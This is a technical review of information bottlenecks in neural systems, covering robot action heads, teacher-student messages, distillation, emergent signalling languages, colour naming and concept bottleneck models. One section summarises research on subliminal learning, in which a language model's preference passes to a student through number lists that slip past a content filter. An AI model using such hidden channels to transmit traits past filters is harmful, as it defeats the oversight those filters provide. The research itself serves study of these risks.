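Many recent robots combine a vision-language model, trained on images and text, with a smaller action head that produces movements. The designer has to choose which of the model's layers to feed into the action head. In *The Layer Mystery of VLA*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained action heads on every layer of three frozen vision-language models and tested them on two sets of simulated manipulation tasks, LIBERO and CALVIN. They trained each version three times.

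| Model | Tasks | Best layer | Success at best layer | Success at deepest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos, 28 layers | LIBERO | 15 | 76.3% | 62.9% |
| Qwen, 28 layers | LIBERO | 3 | 76.8% | 55.6% |
| ABot, 36 layers | LIBERO | 31 | 98.4% | 96.6% |
| Cosmos, 28 layers | CALVIN | 11 | 64.4% | 39.6% |
| Qwen, 28 layers | CALVIN | 16 | 64.7% | 36.0% |
| ABot, 36 layers | CALVIN | 12 | 66.1% | 48.8% |

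The best layer was never the deepest, and no single depth was best in every case. Of 54 combinations of layers, 47 did worse than the best single layer. Five of the seven exceptions used the same method, and a further test indicated that its advantage came from a different action head design. The comparison somewhat favours single layers, because the best of 28 or 36 noisy results tends to look better than it is.

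Each layer computes its output from the previous one, so a deeper layer can't contain more information about the right action than an earlier one. If the deeper layer works better, its information must be easier to use or to learn from.

A set of layers likewise contains exactly as much information as its shallowest layer, because the action head could in principle compute the others from that one. Yet the sets beat their shallowest layer in about half the cases. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of information can't explain this, and that how a layer arranges the information may matter.

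They also looked for a faster way to choose a layer. Their best method trains a small network to identify which input in a batch belongs to a given action. Choosing the layer on which this works best gave results an average of 3.7 percentage points below those of the best layer, while always using the deepest layer gave results 17.9 points below. The method used 9 to 33 times less computing time than training and testing an action head on every layer. It selects among messages that the model already produces, so it does not test whether an action head would learn better from a deliberately narrowed message.

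## Compressed messages from teacher to student

A robot's vision model sends its action head a message about the present scene. A teacher network instead sends a student network a summary of what it has learned about a task, so that the student doesn't have to learn the task from scratch. Engineers usually give the student as much of the teacher's knowledge as they can, but a few experiments limit the message to a handful of numbers. These experiments show what a short message must contain to be useful to another network.

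### A maze in five numbers

*A framework for the emergence and analysis of language in social learning agents* (Wieczorek, Tchumatchenko and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, built around small mazes. Each maze is a 4-by-4 grid, with at most one wall square in the training mazes. The student starts in the bottom left corner and must reach a goal square. The possible combinations of walls and goals make 225 tasks, and a separate teacher learned each one by trial and error.

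A trained teacher produces a table of action values, which estimate the future reward for each move from each square. With 16 squares and four moves, the table has 64 entries. An autoencoder compresses the table into a five-number message. The student receives this message and its own position but can't see the walls or the goal, so it depends on the message for both.

Identifying one of 225 tasks takes fewer than 8 bits, and five numbers can hold far more than that. The sender could therefore number the tasks arbitrarily, and the student could memorise a route for each number. This would work in training but fail on any new maze.

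The full training loss for the autoencoder has three parts:

loss = (1 − κ)‖Q′ − Q‖ + κ‖m‖₁ + ζL

Q is the teacher's table and Q′ is the version that the autoencoder rebuilds from the message m. The second part adds up the sizes of the five numbers, which pushes them towards zero. L measures the student's failures, and κ and ζ set the weights. In detail,

L = (1 − γ)(1 − P)⁴ + γ‖S‖/8

where P is the probability that the student has reached the goal after the smallest possible number of steps. S is the student's own table of values, and the term that contains it only keeps those values small.

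The fourth power stops training from sacrificing a few mazes. Suppose one student always solves the first of two mazes and never the second, while another solves each half the time. With a plain penalty of 1 − P, both students would have an average penalty of 0.5. Raising the penalty to the fourth power leaves the first student's average at 0.5 but lowers the second's to 0.0625.

### What the five numbers describe

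Wieczorek and colleagues first trained the autoencoder without the student's loss term, so the message only had to be small and contain enough information to reconstruct the table. Differences between groups accounted for 87.5% of the variation in the messages when they were grouped by wall position, and 13.3% when they were grouped by goal.

The way the tables are built probably explains this. A wall square has four zeros, while the best moves elsewhere have values between about 1.4 and 2, so moving the wall changes several entries a lot, whereas moving the goal by one square changes many entries by only a little over 0.1. A sender that has to rebuild the table should therefore encode the wall first, whether or not the student needs it, just as a β-VAE first encodes whatever affects the most pixels.

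With the student's term in the loss, wall position accounted for 65.5% of the variation in the messages and the goal for 34.2%. The messages also separated by whether the student's first move should be up or right. Wieczorek and colleagues conclude that feedback makes the messages prioritise the goal over the layout. Their figures support a shift towards the goal, but the wall still accounts for nearly twice as much of the variation.

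Students solved more mazes, both familiar and new, with these messages. The messages had five numbers under both objectives, so the change of objective must have made the difference. It may have worked partly by letting more information through. The messages became less sparse, and the teachers' tables could be reconstructed from them more accurately, which is surprising because the new loss had an additional aim. Wieczorek and colleagues suggest that features useful to the student also help to reconstruct the table. A simpler possibility is that larger messages helped the student enough to outweigh their penalty, and also had room for more detail.

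Similar tasks also tended to get similar messages. With feedback, the distance between messages rose more steeply with the distance between tasks, which Wieczorek and colleagues interpret as a sign of compositional language. But the slope also rises if all the messages move further apart, and their total variation was about 2.5 times greater with feedback.

### Wrong messages, new mazes and new goals

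To check whether students used the messages, the researchers gave some students a message about a randomly chosen task. They also compared the students with two random walkers, one of which never bumped into walls. A maze counted as solved if the student's route was less than twice as long as the shortest one.

Students were trained on seven sets of goals. In every set, students with the right message did better on the training goals than students with the wrong message, and better than the careful random walker. Only the message differed between the two groups of students, so this is basic evidence that they used it. Students with the wrong message still did slightly better than the random walkers, perhaps because every message favoured first moves that avoid the outer walls. This makes them a fairer comparison than the random walkers for students with the right message.

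The new mazes had two wall squares, which gave 101 layouts and 1,313 tasks. A student facing a new maze still received a message about that maze, so this tested whether it could interpret unfamiliar messages. It could when it had trained on the goal. Success rates fell, but the student did better with the right message than with either control for all seven sets of goals.

Unseen goals were much harder. Students generalised well only when their training goals formed a checkerboard, so that every unseen goal was next to squares they had trained on. With four other sets of training goals, which left larger areas of the grid without any, students in familiar layouts did no better than the careful random walker. For three of those four sets, students still did better with the right message than with the wrong one, so the message helped somewhat.

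These students could fill gaps between goals they knew but could rarely go beyond them. They may never have learned to interpret messages for goals outside that range, so their failures don't show that the messages lacked the goals' positions. A goal's position can be recoverable from a message even when transfer fails, because recovery depends on the teacher while transfer also depends on what the student has practised.

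In another test, Wieczorek and colleagues froze the messages and trained new students to use them. The new students did well with both kinds of message, and better with the kind shaped by feedback on an earlier student's success. So those messages were useful to more than the student that had shaped them, although all the students had the same design.

### When the student becomes the sender

A student that has received a message produces its own table of action values. The researchers passed this table through the same encoder and gave the resulting message back to the student. Wall position accounted for 3.3% of the variation between these new messages, no more than expected by chance, and the goal accounted for 77.6%.

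The student solved fewer mazes with the new messages than with the teacher's. It could still use them for familiar goals, even in new layouts, but on unseen goals it usually did no better than the careful random walker. We should expect this if each receiver keeps only the information it needs. The student's table has to lead it to the goal, but its training didn't require the table to record walls away from its route. Language evolution researchers study such losses over many generations, whereas this experiment covers a single step.

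Wieczorek and colleagues also excluded about 30% of the 25 sets of messages they trained, because in those sets the right message helped less on trained tasks than the wrong message or random movement did. The remaining sets were therefore bound to look useful on those tasks. With all 25 sets included, success was lower, but the right message still beat the controls wherever it had with the selected sets.

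The experiments are good evidence that the objective matters, but they don't show how the size of the channel affects what the messages contain, or that messages of five numbers work better than messages of fifty.

### A robot that estimates the message for itself

A teacher can also use facts that the student will never observe. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, used this to help a four-legged robot adapt to slippery ground and heavy loads. Their method, rapid motor adaptation, has three stages:

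1. In a simulator, an encoder receives 17 facts that a real robot can't measure directly, including its load, the strength of its 12 motors and the friction of the ground. It compresses them into eight numbers. A walking policy uses those numbers along with the state of the robot's body, and the encoder and policy learn together from reward.
2. A second network, the student, sees only the robot's movements and commands from the last half second. It learns to estimate the eight numbers.
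3. On the real robot, the student replaces the encoder.

This can work because the same command to move a leg produces different movements on ice and on carpet. During the second stage, the simulated robot walks using the student's own estimates. These are poor at first, so the student learns from stumbles as well as from good walking.

The table gives success rates in the simulator under conditions slightly more extreme than those in training.

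| What the policy receives | Success |
|---|---|
| The true eight numbers | 76.2% |
| The student's estimate of the eight numbers | 73.5% |
| No message, with training to cope with all conditions | 62.4% |
| An estimate of the 17 facts | 56.5% |
| No estimate, though the policy was trained to use one | 52.1% |

Estimating the compressed message worked far better than estimating the facts. Kumar and colleagues explain that different facts can have the same effect on movement. A heavier load and weaker motors, for example, might both make the legs lag behind their commands. The student can't tell these cases apart, but that doesn't matter if the same response works for both. A message that represents both cases the same way is easier to estimate and still sufficient for control.

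This is some of the better evidence for a compressed message in a practical system, but the successful message both has fewer numbers and comes from an encoder that learned from reward. Testing a learned message of 17 numbers would show which difference matters.

The real robot handled conditions it had not been trained on. Training in simulation used loads of up to 6 kg, but the real robot could carry 12 kg, its own weight, with a high success rate over a few trials. Without the student's estimates, it stopped moving forward when the load exceeded 8 kg. With the estimates, it also managed the stairs on a hiking trail in 70% of trials, although the simulator had no stairs.

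The evidence about what the eight numbers represent is weaker. In one trial, two of the numbers changed when the robot stepped onto oily plastic, and they stayed changed after its gait had recovered, while the ground was still slippery. The message evidently contained some information about the slip, but a plot of two numbers from one trial doesn't show that either of them represents friction.

### Soft labels are a rich channel

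Ordinary knowledge distillation does not limit the size of the message. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) aimed to transfer what a large network had learned to one that needed less computation to run. They trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer, known as soft labels. For example, a network given an image of a BMW assigns "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it assigns "carrot". Such differences contain much of the teacher's information about how things resemble each other.

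A hard label for one of ten digits carries at most 3.3 bits. A soft label has ten probabilities, nine of which can vary independently, so its capacity depends mainly on their numerical precision. Many of them are so close to zero that they would hardly affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the teacher's score zᵢ for each answer by a temperature T before converting the scores to probabilities:

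pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

For three answers with scores of 10, 5 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005%. A temperature of 5 gives about 67%, 24% and 9%, and the student can learn from all three.

The large network made 67 errors on test images of handwritten digits. A smaller network made 146 when trained only on hard labels, and 74 when also trained on the teacher's soft labels. In another experiment, the student was trained without any images of the digit 3. It still classified 87% of the 3s in the test set correctly, and 98.6% after Hinton and colleagues raised its general tendency to answer "3" by an amount they chose using the test images. The student's information about 3s came almost entirely from the small probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

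The effect was also large in speech recognition. A network trained on 3% of the data with hard labels identified 44.5% of short sound segments correctly. When trained on the same 3% with soft labels from a teacher that had learned from all the data, it identified 57.0%, close to the 58.9% of a network trained on everything.

When the digit network had only 30 units in each layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher ones. Lower temperatures reduce the influence of the least likely answers, so this result hints that a very small student may do better with a simpler message.

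Soft labels can even transmit facts that follow no pattern. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained a teacher based on GPT-2, an early language model, to memorise 6,000 random sequences of numbers, each with a random label from 1,000 possibilities. Students that learned from the teacher's soft labels for 20% of the sequences were right on 21% of the rest, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Accuracy on the remaining sequences rose to 52% for students trained on half of them and 65% for those trained on 80%.

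A simpler network shows how this is possible. Suppose the teacher computes a score, a weighted sum of 1,600 inputs, and uses it to answer yes or no. Each exact score gives the student one equation about the 1,600 weights, so about 1,600 scores are enough to determine them all. The student can then reproduce all the teacher's answers, including arbitrary ones it has never seen. In the experiment, students recovered at least 99% of the hidden labels with about the predicted number of scores.

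Behrens and Zdeborová also found a case where students did better with labels that carried less information. The task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They stopped training some teachers when the teachers had memorised their training sums but had not yet learned the rule. At a temperature of 10, students learned to reproduce the memorised sums, including ones the students hadn't been shown, but they also copied the teachers' failures on other sums. At a temperature of 0.1, the labels contained little beyond the correct answer, and students with enough examples learned the rule and did better than their teachers.

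This fits the hypothesis that limiting a message can improve generalisation, but the limit worked by removing the teacher's misleading detail. The students learned the rule from the sums themselves, and failed when they had too few. The experiments use small networks and artificial data, so we can't tell from them how often this happens in practical distillation.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

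A message can also carry more than it appears to when it consists only of ordinary symbols. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model could pass on a preference through lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and examine when it works:

1. An instruction tells the teacher that it loves cats.
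2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The student, which starts as the same model but without the instruction about cats, trains on 10,000 of these lists.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

In one set of runs with Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model, the share of answers that mentioned cats rose from 9.5% to 39.0%. Each three-digit number can carry nearly ten bits, so the lists can easily encode a slight bias. The filter restricts what the lists appear to be about but hardly reduces how much information they can carry.

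Schrodi and colleagues found that the trait passes through the few positions at which the teacher and student would choose different numbers. When they excluded those positions from training, the student no longer picked up the trait. Zur and colleagues suggest that making a word such as "owl" more likely also makes certain unrelated numbers more likely, because the model's output layer can't adjust every probability separately.

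The result depends heavily on how the student learns. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a model's original weights unchanged and adds a correction made from two small matrices. The rank of the correction limits how many independent directions it can have. At rank 2, 10.7% of the student's answers mentioned cats, close to the original rate. The figure rose to 39.0% at rank 8 and fell to 1.4% at rank 128. The best rank differed for other animals and was much higher for eagles. The effect vanished when the researchers allowed all the weights to change.

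Nief and colleagues suggest that at some ranks the student reproduces the teacher's pattern of digits by adopting the preference behind it. With more room to change, it may learn the digits directly. If so, the student did roughly what the bottleneck hypothesis predicts. The teacher's preference for cats was a hidden cause of the lists, and the student recovered it when it had limited room to change, although the designer didn't want it to. Nief and colleagues leave open whether this is impressive generalisation or a brittle quirk.

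The effect was fragile. The student trained with a standard opening instruction that identified it as Qwen. Removing this instruction before asking about animals cut the share of answers mentioning cats from 39.0% to 2.6%. In a further test, applying the learned correction only while the model processed the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect. Applying it everywhere except at that word left almost none.

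In these experiments, transmission therefore occurred when the student started as the same model as the teacher, had a suitable limit on how it could change, and answered in a familiar context. Nief and colleagues didn't test students built on a different model, so their results don't show whether the shared origin is essential. They found almost no effect with Llama 3.1, even when the teacher was the same model. Cloud and colleagues had found a more reliable effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service adjusts those models, so outsiders can't check whether LoRA explains that result too.

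## Signalling systems that agents learn and pass on

In the maze experiments, the teacher already knew the task and sent the student a few continuous numbers. Two agents in a signalling game start without a shared code and must develop one from discrete symbols. To find out which pressures give a code its structure, researchers have limited the channel, the size of the agents and how much each new agent can learn from the one before.

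### Two codes for four objects

The philosopher David Lewis described signalling games in 1969. In a common version, a sender sees an object, such as a red circle, and sends a short string of symbols. A receiver reads the string and must pick the red circle out of several objects or, in another version, reconstruct the object's description. Both agents get a reward when the receiver is right. The symbols mean nothing at first, and training strengthens whatever use of them earns rewards.

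Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, compare two codes for four objects:

| Object | Compositional code | Arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|
| Blue box | aa | ba |
| Red box | ba | aa |
| Blue circle | ab | ab |
| Red circle | bb | bb |

In a compositional code, the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts. Here the first letter gives the colour and the second gives the shape. In the arbitrary code, the second letter still gives the shape, but a first letter "a" means red for a box and blue for a circle. Both codes give each object its own message, so agents that know all four messages always win.

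Suppose a newcomer has seen only the messages for the two boxes. Under the compositional code, it can tell that the first letter changes with the colour, and guess that circles have "b" as their second letter. It then knows the whole code. Under the arbitrary code, the same reasoning gives the wrong messages for both circles.

A newcomer can work out a compositional code for objects in eight colours and eight shapes from nine well-chosen examples, but has to learn an arbitrary code object by object. If there are exactly 64 two-letter messages for the 64 objects, the formulas that Ren and colleagues give imply that only about one in 4 × 10⁷⁹ of the unambiguous codes is compositional. Rewarding agents for winning the signalling game doesn't favour compositional codes over the other unambiguous ones.

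The usual measure of structure is topological similarity, the correlation between how different two objects are and how different their messages are. It is 1 for the compositional code in the table.

### What a small sample does over generations

Simon Kirby and colleagues used iterated learning, in which each generation learns from a sample of the previous one's messages, to explain how languages acquire structure. A learner that has seen messages for 20 of 64 objects has to produce the other 44 itself. It can reproduce them correctly if the code is compositional, but will probably change most of them if the code is arbitrary. Arbitrary codes therefore keep changing, while compositional ones can survive. This transmission bottleneck limits the number of examples a learner sees but not the length of the messages.

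Learning from a small sample isn't enough by itself to produce a compositional code, because the easiest code to learn gives every object the same message. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes experiments from 2015 in which codes became degenerate in this way when learners only had to pass them on, and compositional when learners also had to communicate with them. The paper also describes a proof by Griffiths and Kalish that a chain of Bayesian learners converges to the learners' prior, which is what they expected before seeing any data. Iterated learning can therefore amplify a preference the learners already have, whether or not it matches the structure of the world.

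Experiments with neural networks fit this account. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation by Carcassi and colleagues in which 300 generations of ten small networks learned words for quantities. The networks more easily learned monotone words, such as "at least three", which stay true as the quantity grows. Over the generations, this bias in individual networks became a feature of the whole language. In *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019), compositional codes became dominant with two encodings of the same objects but never developed with a third, so the learners' biases depended on how the input was encoded.

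The sample's contents matter as well as its size. De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space*, made some meanings more common than others. When they varied the frequency of parts of meanings instead of whole meanings, the language failed to pass from one generation to the next. They conclude that frequency can shape a language only when it applies to units that learners can acquire whole.

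### A neural version of iterated learning

Ren and colleagues adapted the method to two neural networks, using objects with eight colours and eight shapes. Each generation goes through five steps:

1. The program replaces the sender and the receiver with new, untrained networks.
2. The new sender trains for a limited time on pairs of objects and messages from the previous sender.
3. The new receiver learns to interpret the new sender's messages by playing the game, while the sender stays fixed.
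4. Both agents play together and learn from rewards, which removes ambiguous messages.
5. The sender produces messages for the objects, and these become the training data for the next generation.

The researchers held back some objects during training and then tested the agents on them. In every version, the agents won at least 94% of games with the training objects. The table gives their success rates with the held-back objects.

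| Agents replaced in each generation | 8 objects held back | 32 objects held back |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Receiver only | 9.4% | 11.6% |
| Sender only | 59.8% | 21.0% |
| Both | 84.7% | 55.8% |

Replacing both agents also produced a far more structured code. In one example, its topological similarity was 0.93, compared with 0.23 for a code from agents that were never replaced. In the more structured code, the first letter of each message nearly always gave the colour and the second gave the shape.

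The pressure here came from limited learning time, mainly the sender's. The old sender supplied messages for all the training objects, so the new sender didn't have to learn from a small sample. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) notes that most neural versions of iterated learning limit how much a learner can extract from its examples, whereas Kirby's limits how many examples it gets.

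Limiting training time helps because a network learns regular codes faster. When it adjusts its message for a blue circle, its messages for a blue box and a red circle tend to change in the same direction. This helps if the three messages should share letters, but otherwise it interferes with learning. Ren and colleagues found that a sender trained on an unstructured code initially produced messages with more structure than its training data and only later copied the irregularities, so stopping training early preserves the extra structure.

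Agents that stop copying too early have little to pass on. With 100 rounds of copying per generation, the final codes had a topological similarity of 0.20 and the agents won 29% of their games. The similarity reached 0.94 with 2,000 rounds but was lower, at 0.84, with 8,000.

The size of the channel had much less effect on success with new objects. With eight symbols to choose from in each of two positions, a message can carry at most 6 bits, exactly enough to give each object its own message. With 72 symbols, it can carry over 12 bits. As the number of symbols rose from 8 to 72, topological similarity fell from 0.99 to 0.79, but success with new objects fell only from 87% to 83%.

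Training can also favour structured codes without passing them through generations of agents. In *Accelerating language emergence by functional pressures*, Vithanage, Wijesinghe and colleagues (2023) trained a single pair of agents and added a loss term that rewards topological similarity. Another version instead rewarded few, strong links between concepts and symbols. Both helped agents handle new objects, even when they trained on only 10% of the data, and the second worked better. The structure came from the designer's objective, without any change in the channel or the sample.

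### Agents that send no more than they need

The information bottleneck objective explicitly penalises information. Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2020), in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, found that agents may limit the information they send even without such a penalty. A sender received an eight-bit number and sent one of 1,024 symbols, so a message could carry up to 10 bits. The receiver was given some of the number's last bits and had to produce the whole number. The sender's input did not depend on how many bits the receiver had, but the messages carried close to the number of bits the receiver lacked.

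A game with images gave a similar result. The receiver had to sort pairs of handwritten digits into between 2 and 100 groups, and the messages carried little more information than needed to name the group. Kharitonov and colleagues analysed only agents that had learned the game, about a fifth of the total with one training method. Among the agents analysed, messages that began with too much information lost some during training, and those that began with too little gained some.

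In one exception, the messages still carried several bits of information even though the receiver already knew the whole number. These messages failed the test for causal use, because shuffling them made almost no difference to the answers. The receiver was ignoring them, so the sender had no pressure to send less information.

The agents sent less information when their messages more closely resembled definite symbols during training, which the researchers controlled with a temperature setting. The channel's nominal size stayed at 10 bits throughout, so it can't explain why the agents sent so little. More symbol-like channels also made it harder to memorise random labels. When the researchers gave every training image a random label, networks joined by an ordinary continuous layer learned nearly all the labels within 150 rounds of training. With a strongly discrete channel, accuracy was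 still below 20% after 200 rounds.

Agents that send only the information a task requires may not send the concepts we would choose. Kharitonov and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which agents had to tell apart photographs from about 500 categories, such as cats and dogs. The agents' messages described low-level properties of the images. Naming one of 500 categories takes about 9 bits, while comparing the brightness of two pictures takes far fewer. The agents had learned an efficient way to do a task that didn't require naming categories, just as the minimal sufficient statistic for the coin flips left out the individual results.

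### Small agents and wide channels

A compositional code can require a wider channel than an arbitrary one. *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning* (Resnick, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with five colours and five shapes. Numbering the 25 combinations takes 5 bits, while describing colour and shape separately takes 3 bits each, or 6 in total. But an agent has to remember 25 entries for the numbered list and only ten for the separate descriptions. This suggests encouraging compositional codes by limiting the agents' memory instead of the channel.

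Resnick and colleagues expected compositional codes to appear when agents are large enough to learn the pattern but too small to memorise every example. They used a million objects, each described by six attributes with ten possible values apiece. Numbering the objects takes 20 bits, and encoding each attribute separately takes 24. They varied the channel from 19 to 25 bits and the agents' size from about 72,000 to more than a million parameters.

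They found the lower end of the range. No agents succeeded with 20 bits or fewer, and larger agents needed fewer bits than smaller ones. The smallest successful agents needed a channel wide enough to describe each attribute separately. Narrowing the channel further would have worked against the structure the researchers wanted, because such a code would no longer fit.

Resnick and colleagues didn't find a size above which agents usually memorise the examples instead of learning a compositional code. Agents large enough to memorise the examples seldom did so. One exception was a pair with 971,400 parameters and a 24-bit channel, which got all the training objects right and none of the validation objects. Resnick and colleagues suggest that even their largest agents may have been too small to memorise everything, or that this kind of network may favour compositional codes anyway. The experiment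 shows that agents can be too small for the task, but it gives no evidence that making them smaller improves the code.

### Generalising without a compositional code

In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) tested whether compositional codes generalise better. Their receivers had to reconstruct objects with two to four attributes, including combinations absent from training. The variety of objects made the biggest difference. Agents trained on small sets of objects often failed with new combinations, while those trained on large sets were almost always right. This held even when the number of training examples stayed the same, so the agents benefited from seeing each attribute value alongside many others.

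The researchers measured compositionality in several ways, including whether each position in a message describes a single attribute. For each position, they took the information the symbol gives about the attribute it describes best, subtracted the information it gives about the next best, and divided by the total information in that position. They then averaged the results over positions. The compositional code in the first table scores 1, and the arbitrary one scores 0.5 because only its second letter describes an attribute by itself.

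At least one measure of compositionality correlated significantly with success on new combinations in only four of 141 settings. In one setting, codes that were right on more than 98% of new combinations scored from 0.02 to 0.72 on a positional measure of compositionality. However, 90% of the codes that scored above 0.5 were right on more than 80% of new combinations. So a compositional code usually generalises, but agents can also generalise without one.

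In one successful code, the objects had two attributes with 100 values each, and the messages had three symbols. The third symbol alone let the receiver identify one attribute 89% of the time, and the second alone let it identify the other 68% of the time. The first symbol gave almost no information by itself, but it resolved the remaining ambiguities when combined with either of the others. Someone who interpreted each symbol separately would understand most of the code but not the purpose of the first symbol.

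Chaabouni and colleagues also found that agents failed to learn when the channel had just enough messages to give each object its own. Among settings with at least 625 objects, the smallest channel that worked had on average 5.9 times as many messages as there were objects, or about 2.6 spare bits. Widening the channel further didn't harm generalisation. In these experiments, variety in the training data was what helped agents generalise.

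Compositional codes had an advantage when a new receiver had to learn them. The researchers froze successful senders and trained new receivers on their messages. For receivers of the original design, the score for position correlated with learning speed at 0.87 and with success on new combinations at 0.80. For a different kind of network, the correlations were only 0.35 and 0.50. This supports the idea that structured messages make modules easier to exchange, though the evidence is weaker when the new module has a different design. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, found that even this advantage depends on the task. On some tasks, agents learned non-compositional codes just as fast or faster.

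These findings seem to conflict with those of Ren and colleagues, who reported a correlation of 0.93 between topological similarity and success with new objects. They obtained that figure by varying how long agents trained on the previous generation's messages, which could have affected both quantities. They also used only 64 objects, and Chaabouni and colleagues would expect ordinary agents to generalise poorly with so few. Repeated relearning may be most useful when the training data contain too few combinations to reveal the pattern.

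### Hidden physical properties

*Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) tested iterated learning on physical properties that aren't directly visible in a picture. The sender got its information from DINOv2, a pretrained image network, and described the properties with two symbols, each chosen from five. That allows 25 possible messages, or about 4.6 bits.

With iterated learning, 43 of 80 runs produced codes that counted as compositional, and these generalised better than the rest. Without it, agents were right 93.6% of the time in training but only 77.7% on new cases, so the two-symbol channel alone was not enough to make them generalise well. A penalty meant to make messages more efficient didn't replace iterated learning either.

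The image network also had to stay frozen. When the researchers let it change along with the agents, the fit to the training data improved but generalisation got worse, because the image network could adapt its features to get around the limit. The agents could only describe properties that the image network had already captured.

### Language models that learn from language models

A language model that trains on text from an earlier model is also part of a chain of learners. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* uses iterated learning to explain model collapse, the loss of variety and quality that can follow when this training is repeated over many generations of models. On this view, models drift towards what was already easy for them to learn, and a tighter transmission bottleneck should change how fast they drift.

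The same theory explains why such a chain may not become more useful. Training on earlier output rewards imitation, and imitation alone does not favour keeping distinctions that are hard to learn. In Ren and colleagues' method, the game between sender and receiver preserves those distinctions. *Searching for Structure* (2024) gives language models a similar game. One model describes an object in an artificial language, and another has to identify it among four distractors. The models swap roles between turns.

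### Colour names

Human colour vocabularies provide an independent test of these ideas. Every language groups millions of distinguishable colours under a limited number of words. More words let a listener identify a colour more precisely, but each word then carries more information. Zaslavsky and colleagues (2018) measured this trade-off in the World Color Survey, which records how speakers of 110 languages name a standard set of colours. They found that the languages came close to the best trade-off the information bottleneck method allows.

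Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*, trained agents to make the same trade-off while also doing a task. Training maximises

λ_U × utility − λ_I × distortion − λ_C × I(X;C)

Utility is success in the task. Distortion measures how badly a listener would reconstruct what the speaker saw, whether or not the task depends on it. I(X;C) is the amount of information the message C contains about the input X, and the three λs are the weights on these terms. The speaker computes a noisy vector, as in the variational bottleneck, and rounds it to the nearest entry in a codebook.

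In the colour game, the listener had to pick the speaker's colour from two options. As the researchers penalized the agents more heavily for conveying information, the agents used fewer words, and categories such as yellow and orange merged. Similar colours also had similar codes. The distance between two codes explained 97% of the variation in the distance between their colours, compared with 76% for arbitrary symbols.

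Tucker and colleagues then looked for the agents whose colour names were closest to those of each human language. They could find similar systems for all the languages only by varying the penalty on information, which controlled how detailed the vocabulary was, rather than the size of the codebook or a limited sample. Because they picked the closest of many agents for each language, the match looks better than it would if they had predicted it in advance. This objective can therefore produce human-like colour names, but it is still unknown whether human languages developed under the same pressure.

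In a separate game where a listener had to move to a landmark, agents earned less reward when the penalty on information was larger. Rewarding accurate reconstruction, by contrast, helped them learn faster. Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025) report the same benefit across three domains in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*.

Other processes might lead to equally efficient names. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) attributes efficient color names to the pressure on each generation to learn the language and use it, which doesn't require speakers to weigh up bits of information.

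Efficiency is also an unreliable sign that a system thinks in human categories. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) grouped concepts by how language models represent them, and scored the groups on how well they balanced compression against lost meaning. The models' groups scored better than the categories people use, but better compression didn't predict more capable models. The paper suggests that human categories score worse because people need them to be flexible.

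## Bottlenecks made of concepts that people have named

Agents that develop their own code may divide up the world in ways that suit their game but make no sense to people. A designer can avoid this by choosing the categories in advance. In a concept bottleneck model, the first module scores the input on concepts that people have named, such as "has wings" or "bone spurs", and the second module predicts the answer from those scores alone. People can read the scores and correct them.

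### Three ways to train the two modules

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) turned ordinary image networks into models of this kind by giving one layer exactly one unit per concept. One model graded arthritis in knee X-rays on a four-level scale, using ten features that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs and joint narrowing. Another classified photographs of birds into 200 species, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Training requires labels for the concepts as well as the answers, but the finished model needs only the image.

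They compared three training methods:

- In independent training, the modules learn separately. The second module learns from the true concept labels, although in use it will receive the first module's predictions.
- In sequential training, the first module learns the concepts, and the second then learns from the first one's scores.
- In joint training, both modules learn together, and the loss is the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts.

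Joint training approaches sequential training when λ is very large, but when λ is close to zero it produces an ordinary network whose middle layer needn't match the concepts.

| Training | Knee grade, root mean square error | Bird species correct | Bird concepts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 75.7% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 80.1% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 82.5% | 9.3% |

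The ordinary network had no concept labels, so the last figure comes from a linear readout trained on its activations afterwards.

The concept layer did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, where the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On the birds, it reduced accuracy by six or seven percentage points when the modules were not trained together, and slightly when they were.

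Koh and colleagues explain the saving in data with a simple case in which all the relations are linear. Let d be the number of inputs, k the number of concepts, and σ_Y² and σ_C² the variances of the noise in the answers and in the concept labels. With many training examples, the independent model's avoidable error, as a fraction of the ordinary model's, is at most

((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

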